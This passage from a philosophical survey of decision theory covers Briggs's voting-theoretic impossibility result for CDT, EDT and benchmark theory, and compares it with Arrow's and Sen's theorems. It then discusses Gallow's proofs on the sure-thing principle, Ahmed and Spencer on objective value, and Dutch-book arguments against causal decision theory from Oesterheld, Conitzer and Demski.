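CDT turns out to be a voting rule in which the selves hand in scores and the agent weights each ballot by the probability of becoming that self. The agent's present probability for a state is an average of the probabilities the selves assign to it, weighted by the option probabilities:

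P(K) = Σ P(Y) × P(K | Y)

Putting this into the formula for causal utility gives

U(X) = Σ P(Y) × U_Y(X)

A weighted average keeps Pareto, because if every self gives X a higher score than Y, so does the average. It breaks Self-Sovereignty, because every self with some chance of existing has a say on every pair. With the three boxes,

U(B) − U(A) = 70a + 70b − 140c

An agent who is 50% likely to take C and 25% likely to take each of A and B values A at 17.5 and B at −17.5, even though the A-self and the B-self both prefer B. If the predictor mistakes people who take C for people who take A, only the C-self's ballot changes, but B's value minus A's becomes 70a + 70b + 70c, which is always 70, so the agent ranks B above A.

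The deliberational versions of CDT break Self-Sovereignty too. In the original case, the agent ends up equally likely to take each box, and all three are worth the same. With the changed predictor, the agent ends up two-thirds likely to take B and one-third likely to take C, and A is then worth 70 less than B or C.

In EDT, each self scores only their own option, and the agent compares these scores. Comparing X and Y therefore involves only the X-self and the Y-self, so EDT satisfies Self-Sovereignty. It violates Pareto in Newcomb's problem, where both selves rank M above L but EDT selects L.

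In benchmark theory, too, each self scores only their own option, but by how far it exceeds the average on that self's ballot. So benchmark theory also satisfies Self-Sovereignty. With two options it respects Pareto, which is why it can recommend M, but with three it can violate Pareto. When the predictor mistakes people who take C for people who take A, every self prefers B to A by 70, but benchmark theory gives both boxes a score of 0. Wedgwood can't fix this by excluding dominated options, because no box dominates another. In Schwarz's case of the red and green buttons, all three selves rank pressing neither button above pressing green, but benchmark theory selects green if it counts every option.

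In Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory*, whether X defeats Y depends only on the two selves concerned, and X always defeats Y if every self prefers X. The defeat relation therefore meets both conditions, so by Briggs's proof it must be cyclic in some cases, including this one. Podgorski accepts the cycle and permits all three boxes. But if we rank the boxes by permissibility instead of defeat, the theory breaks Self-Sovereignty. With the changed predictor, B defeats A by 140 and C by 70, and is the only permissible box. A used to be as permissible as B and is now forbidden, although the A-self and the B-self vote as before.

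For CDT and EDT, the theorem mostly restates problems their critics already knew about. An evidentialist who takes L rejects Pareto in the first case, and a causal theorist who lets option probabilities decide Death in Damascus already relies on something besides the two selves' votes. The theorem matters more for benchmark theory and other theories meant to combine the advantages of both, because it shows in advance that every such theory must violate one of the two conditions in some case.

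### Condorcet's paradox, Arrow's theorem and Sen's liberal

The rankings in the table are the ones in Condorcet's voting paradox, but Briggs's proof does not use majority rule and, unlike Condorcet's paradox, depends on which voter has which ranking. For each pair of options in the table, the only dissenter is the self belonging to the third option. Self-Sovereignty excludes that self's vote, so the remaining votes on each pair are unanimous.

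The clash disappears if the same three ballots go to different selves, so that the A-self ranks the boxes C, B, A, the B-self ranks them A, C, B, and the C-self ranks them B, A, C. The majorities are still cyclical, but the two selves concerned with any pair now disagree about it, each preferring the other's option, as in Death in Damascus, so Pareto and Self-Sovereignty together require nothing.

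A voting paradox can also arise inside one agent without a predictor. The economists David Butler and Pavlo Blavatskyy discuss people who compare risky prospects by asking which is more likely to turn out better. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairs of prizes, the second beats the third just as often, and so does the third against the first. Butler and Blavatskyy conclude that cyclical choices can sometimes be justified. But the average prize is 5 in every lottery, so an agent who goes by expected payoff is indifferent and has no cycle.

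Arrow's theorem, from 1951, is the closest result in voting theory. It applies when there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, at least two. Arrow proved that no rule which turns every possible set of ballots into a ranking can satisfy Pareto, rule out a dictator whose strict preferences always prevail, and satisfy his version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In his version, society's ranking of X and Y may depend only on how each voter ranks X against Y.

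Arrow's condition lets every voter influence the ranking of every pair but limits which of their views count, whereas Self-Sovereignty lets only two voters influence the ranking of a pair but lets a theory use all of their views. Neither condition implies the other. For example, a dictatorship of the A-self satisfies Arrow's condition but violates Self-Sovereignty, because the A-self would also decide between B and C. Arrow therefore has to rule out dictators separately, and Briggs does not.

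A 1970 result by the economist Amartya Sen resembles Briggs's in a different way. Two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by Pareto "Prude" ranks above "Lewd", which makes the ranking circular. Sen concluded that a society cannot always respect both Pareto and even a minimal amount of individual liberty.

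| | Arrow | Sen | Briggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Pareto | Pareto | Pareto |
| Limit on influence | Only the voters' views of X against Y matter for that pair | Two people each settle at least one pair alone | Only the X-self and the Y-self matter for X and Y |
| Ban on dictators | A separate condition | Follows from liberty | Follows from Self-Sovereignty |
| Ballots covered | Every possible set | Every possible set | The cyclical set and its three variants |

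Sen's liberty and Briggs's Self-Sovereignty both reserve particular pairs for particular voters. Sen's condition is stronger on the pairs it covers, because one person's preference settles each of them, so his proof needs only two such pairs. Self-Sovereignty excludes outsiders' preferences about a pair but leaves open what happens when the two insiders disagree, and Briggs's proof has to apply it to all three pairs. The two conditions also need different justifications. Prude has an interest in what he reads, so it is easy to see why he should have the last word on it. Nobody's liberty is at stake when the C-self gives an opinion about A and B, so excluding that opinion requires some other argument.

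### Whether scores get round the theorem

Arrow's result depends on voters submitting only rankings, which don't show how strongly they feel or let us compare one voter's feelings with another's. According to the economist Hammond, the crucial assumption is the refusal to compare people, and a more general rule that drops it can satisfy all four of Arrow's axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* similarly ties the theorem to an economic tradition that admits only orderings. If voters submit comparable scores instead, we can rank the options by their total scores. This ranking respects Pareto, has no dictator, and compares X and Y without using anyone's score for Z.

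Briggs's result applies to theories that use scores as well as to those that use only rankings. A commenter pointed this out under *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, a LessWrong post about the paper, after another commenter, who had not read the paper, wondered whether scores would offer a way around the result. On the face of it they should, because an agent's selves share one set of desires, so their scores can be compared. But in the proof, the A-self and the B-self keep the same scores as well as the same rankings when the predictor's habits change, so the proof constrains a theory that uses the scores just as much.

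Adding up comparable scores escapes Arrow's theorem but not Briggs's, since CDT does exactly that and still breaks Self-Sovereignty. Arrow's independence condition forbids using the scores of other candidates when ranking two candidates, and a sum doesn't need them. Self-Sovereignty forbids using other voters' scores, which a sum over all the voters has to include.

The scores do weaken the case for Self-Sovereignty, though. The A-self and the B-self each prefer B to A by 70, but the C-self prefers A to B by 140. B wins two votes to one if only rankings count, but the preferences cancel out when their sizes are added up. The tie among the boxes that most people would expect therefore looks reasonable for an agent equally likely to take each.

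### Whether selves are voters

On the same page, a reader objected to Jeffrey's slogan itself. People who take up a destructive drug may come to be glad they did, and that is no reason to start. The objection doesn't apply to Briggs's selves, which have the same values and different evidence. The smoker's two possible selves both want to avoid cancer, and disagree only about how likely it is. The objection would be a good one if the selves had different desires, as they do in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. Pettigrew had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and came to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, including the one before adoption and the one after.

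That answers the reader, but it also weakens the analogy. We want voting rules to be fair because voters are separate people who have to live with the result. Only one of the agent's selves will ever exist, and the others lose nothing if the theory ignores their preferences, so fairness can't justify talk of their sovereignty. The theorem doesn't depend on the analogy, since we could restate both conditions as conditions on the rows of a table, without mentioning voters. But the analogy can't justify the conditions. Their justification has to come from what makes evidence relevant to a choice.

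An evidentialist can also object that the ballots record causal utilities, which seems to me the best objection to treating the election as a neutral test. When the L-self ranks M above L, it holds the contents of the boxes fixed and asks what taking M *would* have brought. The evidentialist thinks this is the wrong question but can't offer a substitute ballot, because M has no defined news value for someone certain of having taken L. Pareto then requires the agent to follow a unanimous vote of causal theorists. An evidentialist can consistently refuse, on the same grounds that led them to take L.

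The same reader complained that the result can't distinguish CDT from "evil-CDT", which always picks the locally worst option. Another commenter replied that Briggs offers necessary conditions, so a theory that fails them may still be better than one that fails them more badly. But the conditions do distinguish the two theories, because evil-CDT selects L in Newcomb's problem and so violates Pareto, which CDT satisfies.

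### Whether Self-Sovereignty deserves its place

Of the two conditions, Self-Sovereignty has the weaker support. The argument for it is that an agent deciding between A and B will not become the C-self. But with three boxes available, the choice has not yet been narrowed to A and B, and the agent may well become the C-self. An agent who is 90% likely to take C has good evidence that the predictor guessed C, in which case A holds $100 and B holds a bill. An agent following CDT uses that evidence. A defender of Self-Sovereignty has to say that this is the wrong evidence to use, presumably because the agent would no longer have it after taking A or B.

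This is Joyce's worry about the lazy traveller again, that an agent can overturn evidence about their own choice by choosing. Anyone who shares that worry in Death in Damascus has a reason to accept Self-Sovereignty, while anyone who thinks the traveller should use all their present evidence, including predictions about themselves, has a reason to reject it. The condition therefore isn't arbitrary, but it is roughly as controversial as the dispute over option probabilities, and a causal theorist who has already taken a side in that dispute has no further concession to make.

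Self-Sovereignty also does not rule out benchmark theory's behaviour with hopeless options, since benchmark theory satisfies the condition and still reverses its verdict on the psychopath button. A condition that prevents such reversals has to limit what the theory uses from each ballot as well as which ballots it uses, as Podgorski's four-number condition does.

### When the selves agree

Briggs finds some comfort in the "tickle defence", an argument for EDT that Ellery Eells developed most fully in the early 1980s. It began as a reply to the smoking lesion. If a lesion makes people smoke, it presumably does so by making them want to, and a person can notice that urge (the "tickle"). Once they have, smoking gives them no further evidence about the lesion.

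Suppose that half of all people have the urge, that 90% of these smoke, and that 10% of the others do. Half the people with the urge have the lesion, whether they smoke or not, and so do 5% of the people without it. The lesion always causes cancer, worth −1000, and the pleasure of smoking is worth 10. For someone who knows nothing of their own urges, the chance of having the lesion is 45.5% given that they smoke and 9.5% given that they don't, so

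V(smoke) = 10 − 455 = −445

V(abstain) = −95

and EDT favours abstaining. Now let the person notice the urge. The chance of the lesion is 50% either way, so V(smoke) is −490 and V(abstain) is −500. EDT favours smoking, as CDT did all along.

The urge has made the two selves identical as voters. Each believes that the chance of the lesion is 50%, and each casts the ballot −490, −500. CDT's weighted average of identical ballots is that same ballot, whatever the weights. EDT takes one number from each ballot, which gives the same result as taking both from one. Benchmark theory subtracts the same average, −495, from both numbers, which leaves their order unchanged. In this case, all three theories agree and meet both of Briggs's conditions.

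The theories can disagree even when the selves rank the options the same way. Before the person noticed the urge, the self who smokes valued smoking at −445 and abstaining at −455, and the self who abstains valued them at −85 and −95. Both preferred smoking by 10, yet EDT favoured abstaining. The theories are sure to agree only if the selves agree on the value of each option, which normally means that choosing an option tells the agent nothing new about the state.

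Briggs thinks that most decisions are like this, which is plausible, though nobody has counted. Someone deciding whether to insure a house knows roughly how cautious they are, and they learn nothing about the risk of fire by signing the form. The defence works whenever the link between the choice and the state runs through beliefs and desires that the agent already knows about. Voting theory has similar restrictions. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule produces no cycles if the candidates lie along a line, such as left to right, and each voter prefers candidates nearer to their own position.

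The defence can fail because people misread their own motives. Someone who doesn't recognise a craving may learn of it only by giving in. Whether the defence works against a statistical predictor depends on what the contestant knows. If the predictor goes by age and occupation, and the contestant knows the formula, then taking a box is no evidence about the guess. If the contestant doesn't know what the predictor looked at, the choice may still be evidence however honestly the contestant introspects, in which case EDT will still recommend L.

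Death in Damascus is difficult for another reason. Even complete knowledge of the traveller's beliefs and desires doesn't settle which city they will choose, because the cities are equally attractive and something else has to break the tie. If Death's book is also right about how the tie breaks, the traveller can examine all their beliefs and desires and still learn where Death is only by choosing.

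## Two further proofs, on the sure-thing principle and objective value

Many philosophers dislike relying on option probabilities, as plain CDT does in Death in Damascus, and want a stable theory instead. Gallow proves in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible stable theory can satisfy the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made famous in 1954.

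### The sure-thing principle

Savage's example, which WordDisk's *Sure-thing principle* reproduces, is about a businessman who is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election matters to the decision. He works out that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. He should therefore buy without knowing who will win.

Gallow uses a causal version of the sure-thing principle. Suppose somebody offers you a bet on whether the world will end tonight. If it ends, no money will change hands, so accepting is as good as refusing. You can therefore decide whether to accept by supposing that the world survives. In general, let E be a claim whose truth the choice does not influence. If options X and Y are equally rational supposing that E is false, then X is at least as rational as Y overall if and only if it is at least as rational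 supposing that E is true. The *weak* version applies only when X and Y have the same outcome whenever E is false.

Gallow wants stability because Gallow thinks a permission that lapses as soon as somebody uses it is not a genuine permission. This problem can arise without a predictor. For example, you might travel back in time to save the library of Alexandria, which your history books record as having burned. One of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire, so if you stop one general, the other one had the orders. As in Death in Damascus, plain CDT always favours the option you are less likely to choose.

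For the proof, he calls a theory stable if it can rank all the options, without gaps or cycles, using only each option's payoff in each state and the probability of each state given each option.

He also assumes that no plausible theory permits a *uniformly dominated* option, which pays less than some fixed amount in every state while every alternative pays more than it in every state. Evidentialists can accept this assumption. Although M dominates L in Newcomb's problem, L pays $100 in one state and M pays only $10 in another, so no single amount separates them.

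The remaining assumption concerns risk-neutral people, for whom an even chance of $100 is worth exactly $50. Gallow holds that a stable theory's advice to them should depend only on the table of perspectives. In the small-stakes Newcomb problem, a perfect predictor could fill L and M with the amounts in that table ($90 and $100 if she foresaw L, $10 and $20 if she foresaw M), and a stable theory's verdict should stay the same.

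### Two games with one table

Gallow proves the result with variables and a general lemma, but two games with dollar amounts are enough to prove it. In both games, an agent chooses box A or box B, and a predictor has perfectly predicted the choice.

In the Careless game, the predictor usually puts $100 in the box she predicts the player will not choose. One time in ten, whichever choice she predicted, she puts the $100 in A.

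| Careless game | Ignored her prediction | Used it, foresaw A | Used it, foresaw B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Take B | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If she ignored her prediction, A certainly pays $100 and B certainly pays nothing, so A is better. If she used it, A and B differ only in their labels, so they are equally rational. By the sure-thing principle, A is better overall.

In the Splitting game, she never ignores her prediction. But one time in five when she foresees A, she puts $50 in each box.

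| Splitting game | Foresaw A, split the money | Foresaw A, did not split | Foresaw B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Take B | 50 | 100 | 0 |

If she split the money, both boxes pay the same. If she did not, the boxes again differ only in their labels. So A and B are equally rational overall, even by the weak principle.

However, the two games have the same table of perspectives. Someone who has learned that they took A values A at 0.1 × 100 = 10 in the Careless game and 0.2 × 50 = 10 in the Splitting game. They value B at 0.9 × 100 = 90 in the Careless game and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 90 in the Splitting game. In both games, someone who has learned that they took B values A at 100 and B at 0. A stable theory has to give the same verdict in both games, so it cannot rank A above B in one and equal to B in the other.

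### Keeping the principle or keeping stability

Plain CDT satisfies the sure-thing principle because the agent's option probabilities change with the supposition. Suppose the agent is 50% likely to take A in the Splitting game. Then U(A) is 55 and U(B) is 45. Only people who take A find the money split, so supposing that she did not split it lowers the probability of taking A to 4/9. At that probability, A is still worth more, at about 56 against 44. Since the options aren't tied under this supposition, the principle doesn't imply a tie in the whole game, and there is no contradiction.

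EDT and Barnett's rule favour A in both games. They violate the principle in the Splitting game, where the only thing in A's favour is that taking it is a sign that she split the money. An agent who follows either rule would pay almost $10 to have A instead of B, but would pay nothing if told whether she had split the money, whatever the answer was.

Theories that recommend deliberating to an equilibrium go wrong in the Careless game. The agent ends up 5/9 likely to take A, at which point both boxes are worth 50. Arntzenius's theory, which Gallow counts as stable, therefore permits both, although A is better by the principle. The theories of Skyrms and Joyce, whose advice can depend on where deliberation starts, do worst by this test. Gallow notes that they violate the principle even though they are not stable.

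Gallow's theory, on which agents should choose the act that gives the best news about how much it improves things, also gives up the principle. The benefit is clearest in a version of Death in Damascus where surviving is worth 10 and Death tends to guess Damascus. Death is in Damascus 90% of the time when the traveller goes there, but in Aleppo only 60% of the time when the traveller goes to Aleppo. Under plain CDT, a traveller who is more than 80% likely to go to Aleppo should go to Damascus. On Gallow's theory, the traveller should go to Aleppo however likely they think they are to go there, because a traveller who goes to Aleppo should expect to do 2 worse than they would have in Damascus, while one who goes to Damascus should expect to do 8 worse than they would have in Aleppo. The theory also gives up the requirement to prefer ratifiable options to unratifiable ones and, in rare cases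 with more than two options, dominance.

Philosophers disagree in another debate about how serious it is to give up the sure-thing principle. Lara Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that permits violations of the principle because of people's attitudes to risk. Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that such violations can lead people who make several choices in a row to adopt a plan that is worse than another in every state. Buchak replies that the argument does not show these people to be irrational, though she grants that it reveals some drawbacks. Stable theorists violate the principle for a different reason, so Briggs's argument may not apply to them unchanged.

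### Giving up only part of the principle

Gallow's second proof rules out even the weak version of stability, on the added assumption that the agent can ignore a uniformly dominated option when ranking the others.

There are now three boxes, and the predictor has put $60 in the one she guessed. She guesses correctly two times in six. Three times in six she guesses the next box, in the order A, B, C and back to A, and one time in six the box before. The boxes are perfectly symmetrical, so a stable theory must rank them equally. If she guessed C, A and B are both empty. By the weak principle, A and B must therefore also rank equally supposing that she did *not* guess C. On that supposition, the table of perspectives is:

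| | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having learned only that they chose A | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| Having learned only that they chose B | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Having learned only that they chose C | 45 | 15 | 0 |

C is always worth nothing, and the others are always worth at least 15, so the agent can drop C and the perspective that goes with it. A is then worth at most 24 and B at least 36, so B must rank higher, which contradicts the tie.

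Causal theorists avoid the conclusion by rejecting the new assumption. An agent who is equally likely to take each box, and who then supposes that she did not guess C, values A and B at 30 each, because the C-perspective still counts. Gallow uses a three-door case to show what this commits them to. Door P pays $100, door X costs $100, and door Q holds $101 if a perfect predictor foresaw X and nothing otherwise. Under CDT, someone who is more than about 99% sure of choosing X must choose Q, but if X were not available, they would have to choose P. Verdicts like this one motivate most people who want a stable theory.

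### Certainty about which option is best

Arif Ahmed and Jack Spencer's result is a problem for EDT in particular. An option's objective value, or actual value, is the value of the outcome it would in fact bring about, whatever the agent knows. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, illustrates this with three boxes. The middle box holds $9. One of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other is empty, and the agent has no idea which. If the $10 is in the right-hand box, the agent is objectively required to take that one but rationally required to take the middle one.

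These requirements differ only because the agent lacks information. In *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, Ahmed and Spencer (2019) hold that if options have objective values, it should always be permissible to choose an option that one is certain has a higher objective value than any other. In Newcomb's problem, the contestant is certain that M would bring $10 more than L, and EDT forbids M. Ahmed and Spencer conclude that the argument from this case against EDT fails. An evidentialist could, for instance, object to valuing an unchosen box by what it would have brought, and propose some other account of objective value.

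Their successful argument is that objective value is always Newcombizable, so changing the account of it does not help. The argument is simplest if we assume that the objective value of a chosen option is what the agent gets from it. Suppose X is the better option in two possible situations. In the first, the agent takes X and gets 10. In the second, the agent takes Y and gets 100. If the agent is certain of being in one of these situations, she is certain that X is better, but V(X) is 10 and V(Y) is 100, so EDT forbids X. An account of objective value could avoid this only if nobody who chose a worse option ever ended up better off than somebody who chose the best one. But an heir who buys the worse of two mansions lives more comfortably than a pauper who rents the better of two rooms.

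Ahmed and Spencer disagree about what follows. One is inclined to reject objective values, and the other to reject EDT. Judging by their other work, the first is almost certainly Ahmed, who defends EDT, and the second is Spencer, who is convinced that a rational agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Denying objective values does less damage to EDT than one might expect, because calculating V does not require any fact about what an unchosen option would have brought. There are also independent doubts about such facts. Spencer and Wells acknowledge that an unchosen option may lack an actual value if there is no fact about which outcome would have resulted, as there might not be for a coin that nobody tossed. Bacon (2022), in *Actual value in decision theory*, remarks that surprisingly many decision theories do without any analysis of actual value, and offers a definition of it.

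The reply that options have no objective values is harder to defend outside decision theory. In Schwarz's *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, the amounts in Newcomb's problem are units of moral value, and the agent cares about exactly what matters morally. According to objective consequentialism, on which people ought to do whatever would have the best outcome, she ought to take both boxes, and she knows it. Under EDT, taking both would be irrational. Schwarz thinks the argument extends to nearly every sensible moral theory, since one can restate almost any of them in consequentialist form. An evidentialist who gives this reply must therefore also deny that there is an objective moral "ought".

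The evidentialist cannot avoid the conflict by replacing objective value with what a fully informed agent would choose. As David Lewis pointed out, EDT and CDT agree about what such an agent should choose. A contestant who knew what the boxes held would take M under either theory, whatever the contents.

Another response is to keep objective values but deny that certainty about them settles what is permissible. Muñoz and Spencer (2021), in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, argue on other grounds against the intuition that objective "oughts" are the more authoritative guide once we know them. An evidentialist could try to build on that argument, but would still have to explain why an agent who is certain that an option is best is not permitted to take it.

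### Knowledge instead of certainty

Spencer objects that graded ratifiability can forbid someone to take an option they know to be best. His objection relies on a similar principle about knowledge. Suppose that a perfect predictor has put $1 in envelope A if he predicted that Amelia would take A, or $2 in envelope B if he predicted that she would take B, and left the other envelope empty. A's degree of ratifiability is 1 and B's is 2, so Barnett's rule requires B. But if Amelia knows that she will take A, she can work out that A holds $1 and B is empty, so the rule forbids the envelope she knows to be better. Spencer thinks such rules are too stable, because a theory should sometimes lift a prohibition on an option when someone chooses it, although it should not withdraw a permission when someone acts on it.

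Gallow's *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* accepts that the rule conflicts with the principle and replies that CDT does too. In its example, a predictor put $1 in envelope C if she foresaw Casey taking C, or $1,000 in envelope D if she foresaw him taking D. Suppose Casey is 99.9% confident that he will take C, and knows that he will. He can work out that C holds $1 and D nothing. But U(C) is 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 and U(D) is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so CDT requires him to take D. Spencer's own theory gives the same result.

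A causal theorist could deny that Casey knows what he will do, perhaps because nobody can know this while deliberating. Gallow answers that Barnett could say the same about Amelia. Requiring certainty for knowledge does not distinguish the two cases either. If Casey is certain of what he will do, he may take C, but if Amelia is certain of taking A, her probabilities given B may be undefined, so Barnett's rule may give no advice.

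Spencer would separate Casey from Amelia by holding that nobody can know that X is better than Y if their expectation of Y's value is higher, a condition that only Casey meets. Gallow gives a counterexample about height. Suppose you know that Grant is six feet tall and are 99.9% sure that Emilia is five feet tall, but there is a 0.1% chance that a ray gun has made her 2,000 feet tall. Your expectation of her height is about seven feet, yet you can still know that Grant is taller. Similarly, it can be rational to insure a house that you know will not burn down, because knowing this is compatible with a small chance of being wrong. Spencer has to say that if buying the insurance is rational, the owner does not know that the house won't burn down, which would rule out a great deal of everyday knowledge.

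Gallow's reply therefore looks successful against the principle about knowledge, but it doesn't help evidentialists with Ahmed and Spencer's principle, which is about certainty. An agent who is certain that X is best assigns zero probability to every state in which X is not best, so U(X) is always the highest. Barnett's rule also selects X if the agent gives both options some probability. Of the three theories, only EDT forbids an option that the agent is certain is best.

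## How a predictor takes money from causal decision theorists

People who take M in Newcomb's problem usually leave with less money than people who take L, and causal theorists reply that the people who take L were offered more. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case that this reply doesn't cover, in which a causal theorist could walk away without a loss but hands money to somebody else. Newcomb's problem as it stands isn't such a case, because a causal theorist who expects the opaque box to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play and so never makes a loss.

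### Two boxes at a dollar each

In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer and the seller both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The table shows the buyer's net gain or loss.

| | Seller foresaw B1 | Seller foresaw B2 | Seller foresaw no purchase |
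|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy B2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A box that the buyer takes holds money only if the seller guessed wrong, so on average it holds 0.25 × $3 = $0.75. Since it costs $1, V is −0.25 for buying either box and 0 for buying neither, so an evidentialist keeps the dollar.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's current probabilities that the seller predicted they would buy B1, B2 or neither. CDT uses these probabilities to evaluate every option. B1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and B2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. The buyer therefore expects at least $1.50 from one of the boxes and buys it, since that is at least 50 cents more than its price. This happens whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, because the seller always leaves at least one box full. As soon as the buyer has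 paid, they agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

Three theories designed to improve on CDT also buy a box at an expected loss. Suppose that the seller's errors fall evenly on the two options the buyer didn't choose. Someone who buys B1 then expects to do 25 cents worse than if they had bought nothing, and someone who buys nothing expects to do about $1.63 worse than if they had bought B1. Barnett's rule and Podgorski's tournament compare these two shortfalls and select the box, because its shortfall is smaller. Benchmark theory compares each option with the average expected payoff of all three, given that the buyer chose that option. It also selects a box, which falls about 71 cents short of the average, while buying nothing falls about $1.08 short.

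### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday

A causal theorist may be unimpressed by an average loss, since the dispute with EDT is partly about which averages matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore construct a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that the agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. They do this by adding a choice before the sale of the box. Offering a refund for a fee after the sale would not work, because a buyer who knew about the refund might foresee using it and never buy.

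The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for 20 cents she will not offer them. She has not tried to predict whether the buyer will accept this deal.

On Monday, the buyer treats Tuesday's choice as an event outside their control. They know they will buy a box, and that whichever box they buy is 75% likely to be empty. Refusing to pay therefore has an expected value of −$0.25 and paying has one of −$0.20, so under CDT they pay. But someone who refuses on Monday and buys nothing on Tuesday loses nothing, whatever the seller predicted, so they end up 20 cents better off in every state than someone who pays.

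An evidentialist who knew that they would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents, so using CDT on Monday is not what causes the loss. Even the seller hopes that the buyer refuses to pay, since she makes 25 cents from the average sale. The scheme would not count as a Dutch book if the seller needed secret information, but she doesn't need any. An outside predictor could fill the boxes, and she could pass them on without looking inside.

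### What the case assumes

The buyer loses money on average despite knowing the rules and how reliable the seller is. The seller doesn't need to be 75% reliable. If she is right 55% of the time, she can fill boxes with $2.10 instead of $3. One box then looks worth at least $1.05 to the buyer, but the box they take holds about 95 cents on average. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

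The case also assumes that the buyer can't randomise in a way the seller can't foresee. A buyer who tossed a coin to pick a box would find $1.50 in it on average and make a profit. But CDT never gives the buyer a reason to toss, as Ahmed's coin showed in Death in Damascus, so someone who always breaks ties alphabetically can follow CDT and lose. If a buyer does toss when indifferent, the seller can watch for the coin and empty both boxes if she sees it. Tossing then *causes* the boxes to be empty, so CDT rules it out and the buyer has to choose without the coin, as in the original case. If she instead predicts the toss and leaves the boxes empty in advance, the scheme may fail, because a buyer who thinks she probably expected a toss will think both boxes are probably empty and keep the dollar.

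The buyer must also be unable to bind themselves on Monday to what they will do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is realistic for humans.

The last assumption is that the buyer is neutral about risk. Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* that CDT recommends the gamble over a safe option in cases of this kind only to people who are neutral about risk. A cautious enough buyer would refuse an even chance of losing $1 or gaining $2. But a seller who predicts better can afford to offer more. If she is right 99% of the time, she can put $50 in each box she expects the buyer to leave. One box then seems to offer at least an even chance of gaining $49 at the risk of $1, which few people would turn down, but the box they buy for $1 holds 50 cents on average.

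### Related arguments

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, uses a similar predictor, the Frustrater, whom he and Wells had introduced earlier. An envelope holds $40, and boxes A and B together hold $100. If the Frustrater predicted that the agent would take A, he put the $100 in B, and if he predicted B, he put it in A. If he predicted the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Since U(A) and U(B) add up to 100, at least one of them is 50 or more, so an agent who follows CDT never takes the envelope.

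Now the agent must enter one of two rooms. Room 1 contains $35, and the Frustrater's game is in Room 2. If the Frustrater is almost perfectly reliable, agents who know they follow CDT expect almost nothing from Room 2, so they take the $35. Spencer puts the value of Room 2 at only $26 even if the Frustrater is much less reliable.

This agent leaves $35 richer, but Spencer objects that they prefer a sure $35 to a choice that includes a sure $40. He argues that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. Such an agent should like the choice in Room 2 at least as much as receiving $40, and therefore more than receiving $35. The principle applies only to agents who expect to choose rationally, because someone who expects to choose badly may have good reason to avoid a choice.

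Ahmed's original bet on the past, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, needs only one choice and no predictor. Suzie believes that the distant past and the laws of nature determine what she does, and that she is still free. Billy offers her two bets on P, the proposition that the distant past and the laws determine that she now takes Bet 2. If P is true, Bet 1 wins her $10 and Bet 2 wins her $1. If P is false, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 loses $10.

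Bet 1 is $9 better whether or not P is true, and Suzie can't now influence the distant past, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But she knows in advance that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, while if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Bet 1 is also ratifiable, unlike any option in the Adversarial Offer, so a causal theorist can't avoid the loss by requiring choices to be stable. This case is easier to challenge in another way, because a causal theorist can deny that P counts as a state, as in the replies to Elga's proof.

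Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, gives another Dutch book in *Dutch-Booking CDT*. The traveller in Death in Damascus, evenly divided between the cities, buys a ticket that here costs 1 and pays 3 if they survive. Immediately afterwards, a bookie offers them 0.5 now in return for 3 if they survive. Having chosen a city, the traveller is sure they will die, so they accept. They have now lost 0.5 whether they live or die.

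This scheme avoids the trouble with refunds because the bookie makes the second offer whether or not the traveller bought the ticket. Refusing the ticket would not stop the traveller from accepting the second offer, so at the time of the choice the ticket still looks like a gain of 0.5. Demski concludes that the causal utility of any option with some chance of being chosen ought to equal its news value.

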